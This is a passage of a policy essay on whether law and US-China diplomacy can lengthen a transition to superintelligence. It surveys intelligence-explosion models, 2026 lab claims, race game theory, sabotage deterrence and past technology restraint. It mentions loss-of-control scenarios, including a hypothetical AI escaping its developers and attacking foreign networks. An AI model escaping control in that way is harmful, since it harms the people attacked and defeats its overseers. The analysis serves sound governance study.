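One input, a λ of 1.40, looks odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume it less than doubles it, because people who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. The result doesn't depend heavily on this value, though. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17.

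The estimate of r is a bigger worry. AI companies acquired far more chips during the years covered by the data, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have come from those chips. In that case, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the initial stage of training, which biases the estimates downward. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the researchers named on published papers, which could bias their estimate either way.

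### Why growth would not become infinite

If r stayed constant above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Nobody expects this to happen, and r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

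*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Most models make the rate of progress proportional to a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A) instead, growth is doubly exponential. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but A remains finite at all times.

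Ord argues that people modelling self-improving AI have neglected the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to help build the next. Unless this time shrinks towards zero, growth cannot reach a singularity, however quickly the improvements grow from one generation to the next. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. According to Chan and colleagues, companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much they could improve it that way.

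The transition doesn't require a singularity. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, which could flatten far above human ability. The generation time matters more for the political question, because governments could lengthen it. For example, a law might require an outside evaluation of each new system before it takes part in research. Ord mentions monthly speed limits and enforced pauses as possible restrictions, but sets them aside to focus on the mathematics.

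Ord also points out that most of these models describe an explosion of efficiency, in which the same chips run more and more AI workers. Superintelligence also requires greater ability. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one, so a thousandfold increase in the workforce might produce less than the models suggest. But if AI could also use its research to become more intelligent, a model of efficiency alone would underestimate progress.

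### Whether chips would hold progress back

A fixed stock of chips might still leave most AI researchers waiting for experiments, unless they can make up for the shortage by choosing and designing experiments better.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly companies shift between two inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that the returns to research effort determine whether progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as knowledge accumulates. Whitfill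 and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing power as a single input, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

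The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If the relevant price is that of computing power, they were replacing labour with it as it became cheaper, but if it is the price of a frontier experiment, they probably spent more because they had no alternative.

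The data cannot show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used one third as much computing power as training in every company and every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong, especially the one about experiments.

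The answer also depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones. If AI gets better at this, it will need fewer large experiments. But if new methods work only at the largest scale, as some existing ones do, the shortage of chips will get worse as models grow. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and Tadepalli leaves limits on computing power out of his model.

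The supply of chips could also grow during the transition. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one research field helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't change this result as long as AI takes over the other tasks quickly enough.

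None of these models contains a variable for what governments do.

| Model | Main result | Place of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, if returns stay at their central estimate | Absent from the calculation; the authors propose rules separately |
| Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years in a simple simulation | Absent from the condition for explosive growth |
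| AI Futures Model | Lifland gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder | An assumption that no substantial deliberate slowdown occurs |
| Whitfill and Wu | An explosion is plausible if labour can replace computing power, and implausible if it cannot | Absent |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Feedback is not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself | Absent from the condition; the authors add that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially |
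| Ord | No singularity unless the generation time approaches zero | Restrictions mentioned, then set aside |

The models are still relevant to one kind of policy, a freeze on the supply of chips. Most of them hold that supply constant to test whether software progress could accelerate by itself. If it could, a government that froze the chip supply would also have to restrict the research or reduce the computing power available for it.

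### What happened in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories disagreed about whether the acceleration had begun. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which gives his account some support.

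Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet at the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

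DeepMind's two statements are compatible. As research becomes harder, a laboratory needs more effort to keep the same rate of progress. AI could be supplying that extra effort, in which case its contribution would be large even though the trend stayed the same. The mood at DeepMind may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely than the October report did.

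Measurements from outside the companies are also inconclusive. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new and steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Amodei dates the change to the summer, so August may have been too early to detect it. Public tests also lag behind what companies use internally, so they could miss the start of an acceleration.

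Even if Amodei is right about the pace, AI may not yet be speeding up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating. A company can double its speed by buying chips, hiring people and giving everyone a better coding assistant, and then stay at the new speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets a stricter test, under which progress has to accelerate with no growth in human labour or computing power. For this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper gives a rough estimate of 9% per point since coding agents appeared. It adds that the figure has been rising and is based on what engineers report about their own productivity.

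In December, Kaplan further supported the software view by writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. If better chips and larger budgets had driven most of that growth, a feedback loop in software would have had less to build on. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms may well explain most of the progress even if companies need large numbers of chips to find them, so we can't infer from Kaplan's evidence what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

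The evidence supports the first premise best. AI already does a substantial part of AI research, and nothing from 2026 suggests that its share will stop growing. The second premise is weaker. AI progress has begun to speed up further progress, but the effect may not be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips.

The third premise, that the transition will take months or a few years, depends on the second. Chan and colleagues' calculation makes 18 months a reasonable estimate if AI does all the research, returns stay high and experiments don't slow the work. Without those conditions, the transition could take much longer. Even Lifland's odds leave a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives more than three years after the Automated Coder. A short transition is a serious possibility, and a government would be unwise to count on a long one, but the models don't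 establish that the transition will be short.

### Whether law has to be fast

The last premise is that law and diplomacy are slower than the transition. Chan and colleagues largely agree. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. But they conclude that governments can still act, and should prepare measures in advance to activate as evidence emerges.

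Governments don't need to act quickly during the transition if the rules are already in force. A legislature could spend five years writing a ban like the one in the previous section's example and still determine how long the transition lasts, provided it finished before AGI arrived. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2028, as some company leaders expect, governments have about two years to put such a rule in place, and if it happens in 2032, they have about six.

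Some political decisions are also much quicker than legislation, because an agency that already has the legal authority to restrict exports or suspend a licence can act without a new law. Chan and colleagues suggest giving governments and data-centre operators a way to pause particular AI research workloads. A pause could take effect almost immediately once the legal powers and technical tools existed. They also suggest using AI to speed up the work of government.

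Legislators who write rules early have to guess what will matter later. California's 2025 transparency law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. To judge by Kaplan's figures, a limit on capability based on that threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, though the threshold had seemed a sensible way to single out the most powerful systems.

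Existing rules may also apply to the wrong stage of development. Companies use their best research systems internally before they release anything. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting requirements either cover this internal use inadequately or don't specify what companies must measure.

Governments could reduce this risk by writing down in advance the conditions under which a restriction would apply. IFP proposes that they identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than today, and companies would face no restriction if the dangerous kind of automation never arrived.

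Such a scheme needs a reliable way to tell when someone has crossed the threshold, and the events of 2026 show how difficult that could be. Suppose the threshold had been a clear acceleration caused by AI doing AI research. Amodei's September essay would have suggested that Anthropic had crossed it. DeepMind's October statement would have suggested that DeepMind had not, and Epoch's index showed nothing unusual in August. Companies that wanted to avoid the restriction could have disputed the evidence for months, which might be a large part of the transition. A threshold based on the share of research that AI does without close supervision would be easier to check, but companies could still argue about what counts as close supervision.

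Regulators with discretion could adapt more easily than a fixed rule. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies, and point to similar arrangements for nuclear power stations and banks. Amodei's plan for pacing also begins by placing external evaluators in the companies. People who see the research every day would probably notice an acceleration before it appeared in public tests, and could also notice if a rule was measuring the wrong thing. But discretion can be abused, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

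Waiting for better information also has risks. IFP expects that if AI research caused serious harm, the public would demand action, and that politicians might respond with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres. Such a measure could lengthen the transition considerably, even if it was a poor way to make AI safer. People who make the speed argument tend to overlook this possibility, because they treat a slow political system as one that does nothing.

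The fourth premise therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. Governments that wait until a rapid transition is plainly under way before drafting legislation or negotiating a treaty will probably be too late to affect its length much. But the returns to research effort and the supply of chips do not determine whether governments will wait, which is a political question.

Advance preparation also requires a government that is willing to restrict its own companies. Chalmers once discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because stopping the work at home would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

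## Whether rivalry between states makes the transition unavoidable

If the cadets and staff at West Point were right, superintelligence could arrive even if every government would have preferred to wait.

People draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between the United States and China. Some think politics decides the transition, because the two governments could together halt it or speed it up. Others think nobody can choose to stop, because a country that did would merely fall behind. The second view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic or under competitive pressure, and that political choice changes little.

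Rivalry between states is a political cause, and it may explain much of why governments and companies hurry, but a single government may be unable to change it. The length of the transition depends on how much governments and companies can slow down despite the rivalry.

### How competition could remove the choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism for this kind of determinism in 2015 and called it "military–economic adaptationism". Groups that adopt power-enhancing technologies gain resources, so they survive and their way of life spreads. Groups that refuse eventually lose their resources to the others or give in. This can happen without anyone planning the overall result or even wanting it.

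In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe agreed with other scholars that technology opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Those scholars had held that technology forces nothing on people.

Dafoe thinks that choice sometimes matters, depending above all on the scale at which one looks. Researchers who study one workshop or city over a few years find people arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs, while those who study whole civilisations over centuries find trends that hardly anyone seems able to resist. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right about their own scale. The strength of competition matters too. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments.

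His main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years, though historians dispute how far guns disappeared. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

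Japan's political decision held for two centuries, partly because the sea protected the country, before competition ended it. The transition to superintelligence, by contrast, might take months or a few years. If competition took generations to harm a state that refused a technology, a ten-year ban would be easy to sustain.

Over such a short period, competition has to influence governments mainly through foresight. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers reject a bad wing without crashing an aircraft. Governments likewise adopt weapons because they imagine facing an enemy who has them. A race to superintelligence would therefore depend on what each government believes about its rival and the technology, and those beliefs can be wrong or change.

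Some statistical evidence supports the mechanism. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, analysed more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted twenty major technologies over the past two centuries. They argue that states adopt technology faster when they face stronger competition from other states. Their data concern the spread of existing inventions, so they provide little evidence about who would invent a superintelligence or when. The finding gives only limited support to determinism, because if the pace of technology rises and falls with international competition, diplomacy that eased the competition could slow the technology.

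Genewein and colleagues, who include Dafoe, use the mechanism to explain why a deliberate slowdown of AI might fail. Sustained rivalry favours technologies that make a state more competitive, whatever their effect on human welfare. Development might also move to countries with weaker rules. But they claim only that these pressures might override a slowdown. For a race to be unavoidable, superintelligence would also have to give its owner decisive power, the leader would have to be able to keep that power, and rivals would have to be unable to detect or punish a country that broke an agreement to stop.

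### Whether the winner would gain decisive power

Advocates of racing believe that the first country with superintelligence would dominate all the others militarily. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and ask what else would have to be true. First, the new military capabilities would have to arrive suddenly. If they grew gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, or use threats and force to stop the leader before it had won. Second, superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Otherwise, a country that had fallen behind in everything else could still resist domination by threatening to destroy the leader's cities.

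*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies electricity, an earlier general-purpose technology that took decades to spread through armed forces and required a broad industrial base. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, being first by a few months would give a country little advantage, and a country with better factories and training might gain more from it than the country that invented it. Superintelligence might shorten the process by designing the weapons and planning the factories, but somebody would still have to build them.

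Decisive power is therefore most plausible if the transition is very fast. According to Katzke and Futerman, that is also when the theoretical risk of losing control of the AI is highest. They take no position on how likely this is. They argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, so nobody can consistently cite its military power as a reason to race while ignoring the danger at home. The few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would gain a similar advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

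### How long a lead would last

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead at about four to eight months. The estimate is a judgement by the group's forecasters, and its low end matches the gap on the Epoch index. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary written before the leaders' May summit, described AI models as hacking weapons that double in capability every four months. At that rate, the American lead would equal one or two doublings.

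Whether such a lead could be decisive depends on how fast the transition is. In the earlier example, where AI takes over the research and nobody restricts it, the transition takes just under seven months. With an eight-month lead, an American company would have superintelligence before its Chinese rival had AGI. With a four-month lead, the rival would already be about 40% of the way through its own transition. If algorithms improved only at their background rate, the transition would take almost three years. When the American company finished, the rival would be 77% of the way through if it were eight months behind, and 88% if it were four. These figures assume that the rival stays the same number of months behind throughout.

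The leader might also lose its advantage through theft. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a major state's intelligence services. If they raced to superhuman AI before fixing this, China might obtain the same capabilities almost immediately. The group thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could even produce a larger lead when it mattered.

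The same forecasters estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The present gap is four to eight months, but closing it would take longer because much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. The estimate implies that, after a halt, China would progress at between one third and two thirds of the current pace.

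A unilateral American halt would therefore slow both countries, at least for a while. That weakens the argument made at West Point, which assumes the foreign project would continue regardless. It doesn't refute the argument, because after about a year the United States would have to resume or lose its lead. But a year is substantial compared with the 18 months that a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take at Chan and colleagues' central estimates. The AI Futures forecasters also see some chance that China would follow an American slowdown, since it too wants AI to develop safely. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again.

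### The race as a game

Game theory helps show when two governments would race even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose each can race or pause, and each values winning the race alone at 4, a joint pause at 3, a race that neither clearly wins at 1, and its rival winning at 0. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the two states do | Payoffs if neither fears losing control of AI | Payoffs if both see a 10% risk of losing control |
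|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other pauses | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

The payoffs in the middle column form a prisoner's dilemma. If China pauses, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in either case, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused.

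The right-hand column shows the outcomes if both governments come to believe that any race carries a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence that nobody can control. Each would count that disaster as a loss of 20, whichever of them had built the system. The expected loss is 2, so the values for both governments are 2 lower in every outcome where either one races.

If China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, with −1 rather than −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare instead. There are two stable outcomes, one where both countries pause and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

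In this example, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once both sides put the risk of losing control above 5%, because the expected loss then exceeds the extra point that a country gains by racing alone. Above that level, each country's best choice still depends on whether it expects the other to pause. At a risk of 10%, the United States should pause only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. At 25%, a one-in-five chance that China will pause is enough.

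Both governments have to fear losing control. If only the United States does, China still gains by racing, whatever the United States chooses. The United States knows this and races too, because racing then gives it a payoff of −1 and holding back gives it −2. Even an American president who was fully convinced of the danger might therefore conclude that the country had to hurry.

Two countries racing each other may take more risks than one country working alone. If joining the race would add more than five percentage points to the chance of disaster, a country would do better to pause, even while its rival raced.

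Some people think a race benefits both sides. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely earn 2 each, while two who both develop it safely earn 1 each. Without any danger, there is no dilemma, and mutual safety earns the players more over the whole game only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth may think it is in the low-risk case, and would then want no agreement.

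### How much fear and trust a pause would need

Katzke and Futerman believe the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, describes the real situation. In their table of payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and cooperating alone 0. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. They infer that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

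That conclusion depends heavily on the small penalty for cooperating alone, which in Katzke and Futerman's table leaves a state just one point worse off than a mutual race. Yet they assume that superintelligence gives its owner decisive power. If a country that paused alone counted its subjection to the winner as −10 instead of −2 in the right-hand column above, it would have to be 90% sure that its rival would pause too before it paused. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race might bring war or loss of control, which would be almost as bad as subjection. The disagreement is over how much worse it is to lose a race than to take part in one.

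They also give an example in which a government knowingly takes a terrible risk. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, building looks safer. A credible agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10% would reverse the result, even if Americans remained just as afraid of China.

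Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the size of the lead to a similar model. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a full pause removes it. Depending on how bad the two states consider a catastrophe, both race, both pause, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth case, the leader is confident enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races.

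Racing is hardest to avoid when the two countries are nearly level, which is a concern if the American lead is only a few months. A pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate doubt about whether either side can build a superintelligence. If that doubt fades as the technology comes closer, a stable pause may become less likely.

Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. Opinion polls are only indirect evidence, since the payoffs that matter are those of the American and Chinese leaders.

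In these models each side chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two developers adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading developer moves ahead of safety, both developers face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the gap. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, only pacing survives, and in between either can happen. Pacing exactly in step with safety pays both sides at least as well as racing forever when

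λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the developers' top speed. A developer's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both developers advance at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast. Pacing would then reduce each developer's profit growth by ten percentage points, so it would be worthwhile if racing carried a risk of disaster of at least 10% a year.

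Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain, though even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking companies and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But nobody in their model wins outright, so if superintelligence offered a permanent victory, the temptation to race would be stronger than they calculate.

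### Whether a rival could see and punish cheating

In a stag hunt, a country mainly needs to know whether the other side is keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman think such promises would be easier to verify for superintelligence than for most military technology, because superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites can observe. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and mechanisms built into the chips could provide more evidence.

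The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, however, that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to reveal cheating often reveals military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman accept this and conclude that controls on AI in general would probably fail, since armies and businesses use much the same systems. They expect controls on superintelligence to be more likely to succeed, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary commercial AI and nothing in the economy would yet depend on it.

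This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence develop new models in the same data centres that serve their customers. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Katzke and Futerman themselves warned that control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Kaplan's report that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations is some evidence that this is happening.

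Hiding progress, even temporarily, makes restraint less stable. Fudenberg and Koh examine a delay between when a company develops a capability and when its rival can observe it. A longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before the other side responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

If one country breaks an agreement, the other can in principle punish it easily by starting to race again. Fudenberg and Koh show that the prospect of a future race can give both sides a reason to hold back today. The threat is a weak deterrent if the cheater can nearly reach superintelligence before anyone notices. Suppose detection takes four months. A cheater whose transition lasts just under seven months would be about 60% of the way to superintelligence when its rival found out. If the transition lasted almost three years, the cheater would be only 11% of the way there. An agreement would therefore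 be much easier to enforce if it took effect before AI could do most AI research, or if it prevented AI from doing so.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that detects a race might sabotage its rivals as well as join the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that states would respond this way to a rival's bid for AI dominance. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack data centres physically. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

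Sabotage could end the prisoner's dilemma even if neither government fears losing control of AI. Suppose that an attack on a lone racer succeeds three times out of four and then leaves both countries with a payoff of 2. The racer's expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from a joint pause. The other country's rises from 0 to 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by joining the race. Pausing is now better for each side whatever the other does. With these numbers, the threat works only if an attack succeeds more than half the time.

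The racer must also believe that its rival would carry out the attack. In the example, attacking is worth only half a point more to the rival than joining the race. If war would lose the rival 20 points, as losing control does, even a 2.5% chance that the attack leads to war would cancel this advantage. Attacks on data centres in a nuclear-armed country could easily carry a larger risk. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but they may also do less damage, and companies can repair software and restart a training run.

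Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat as a reason not to race at all. They worry that a government might wrongly expect a limited strike to stay limited. A country would also have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, so fear of acting too late could lead it to strike a project that posed no immediate danger.

It is also hard to decide what should provoke an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, states retaliate for an event that nobody can miss, whereas AI research advances through many small improvements, most of them invisible from outside. Countries that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide their data centres, spread them out or put them underground, and their rivals would then know less about what they were doing.

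Sabotage could be more useful as a backstop to an agreement. During a long pause, countries would accumulate chips not used to advance AI, and if the agreement collapsed, those chips could power a very fast race. For this reason, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an international deal. This would still depend on diplomacy, which deterrence by sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

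### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay from the student-run journal China Focus, starts from the accord that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima in November 2024, under which a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The accord limits one use of AI but leaves both countries free to make it as capable as they like.

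Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May 2026 with AI on the agenda. According to Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named two risks that needed the leaders' attention: the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI". Fear of runaway AI would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so it matters that a senior American official raised it. The two governments were reportedly considering a dialogue on AI safety at the time. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary said that China had long wanted one but had little willingness to make and keep robust commitments.

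Before further talks in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both countries to discuss slowing AI development together. The summit that month had more modest results, which Berkowitz (2026) reports for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House announced that the two sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. They would also open a channel for communicating about serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

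None of these measures limits what either country may build. An incident channel might still help indirectly. If an American AI escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese networks, for example, the channel could help persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. Regular talks could also show each government how seriously the other takes the danger, information that players in a stag hunt lack. But Trump has said that the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, and a Chinese official who believed this would have little reason to expect American restraint.

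*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it keeps China permanently in second place. The paper therefore recommends that the United States be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

A threat might be necessary even if both countries fear losing control. A joint pause that preserves the American lead may be worth only 1.5 to China instead of 3. China would then refuse to pause, because it would get 2 by racing while the United States paused. If American pressure reduced the value of racing from 2 to 1, China would do better by pausing, and a deal would become possible. The United States could achieve the same result without a threat by letting China narrow the gap before the pause, but that would be hard to defend in Washington.

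Pressure on China to pause has to depend on what China does. If Chinese leaders expect the same punishment whether they pause or race, it gives them no reason to pause. Trade restrictions are one form of pressure, and the United States already limits the sale of advanced chips to China. Those limits would help secure a deal only if Washington credibly offered to relax them in return for a pause, or threatened to tighten them if China refused.

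## Technologies that states and scientists have held back

A deal to slow AI would require two governments to forgo a technology that they expect to be extremely useful. States and scientists have held back useful technologies in several cases, so restraint is possible, although many people doubt that anyone has ever kept it up for long. It is harder to say how often restraint works and whether AI resembles the technologies for which it did.

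### What counts as restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. In a looser sense, the word covers three outcomes: delay, where a technology arrives later than it otherwise would have; limitation, where people develop it but keep it out of some uses or countries; and abandonment, where they stop work on it, or never begin, although they could have gone ahead.

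Even a delay could matter a great deal for the transition to superintelligence. If the transition would otherwise take a year or two, a restriction that collapsed after five years would still have more than doubled its length. Limits on a technology often don't restrict its capabilities, and the Lima accord on nuclear decisions is an example.

A technology can arrive late without anyone having held it back. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. In England, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas lists both as delays, but only the sawmills are evidence that law, or at least a belief about the law, can slow a technology. To learn from a case, we need to know who held back whom, how anyone checked compliance, and whether people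 would have wanted the technology badly enough to build it anyway.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the United States started building a nuclear reactor that was later completed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, attributes this mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The NRC kept tightening its rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, though it never banned reactors. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Checking compliance was easy because every plant needed a licence and nobody can hide a building site of that size.

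AI Impacts estimates that if nuclear power under better rules had replaced coal for a fifth of US electricity, Americans would have saved about $16 billion a year, or 4% of their electricity spending. They would also have avoided about 20,000 premature deaths a year from air pollution.

However, demand for new reactors might have collapsed under any rules. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities had ordered more plants than they needed. They normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41% more. Interest rates also peaked at around 20%, which is ruinous for a project that earns nothing for a decade. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered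 after 1973, and about 40% of all cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Koomey and Hultman argued against blaming the accident and the rules that followed it, but their evidence doesn't rule out earlier rules as a cause. Engineering data give a more direct estimate of what safety rules cost. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that 72% of the rise in the cost of a standard plant between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and on-site supervision. They also found that the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of that increase to safety staff directly interrupting the work. The true share may be higher, since changing rules also forced builders to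 redo finished work, which lowered morale. Regulation was clearly a substantial cause, but nobody can say how many reactors utilities would have ordered in 1985 under the rules of 1965.

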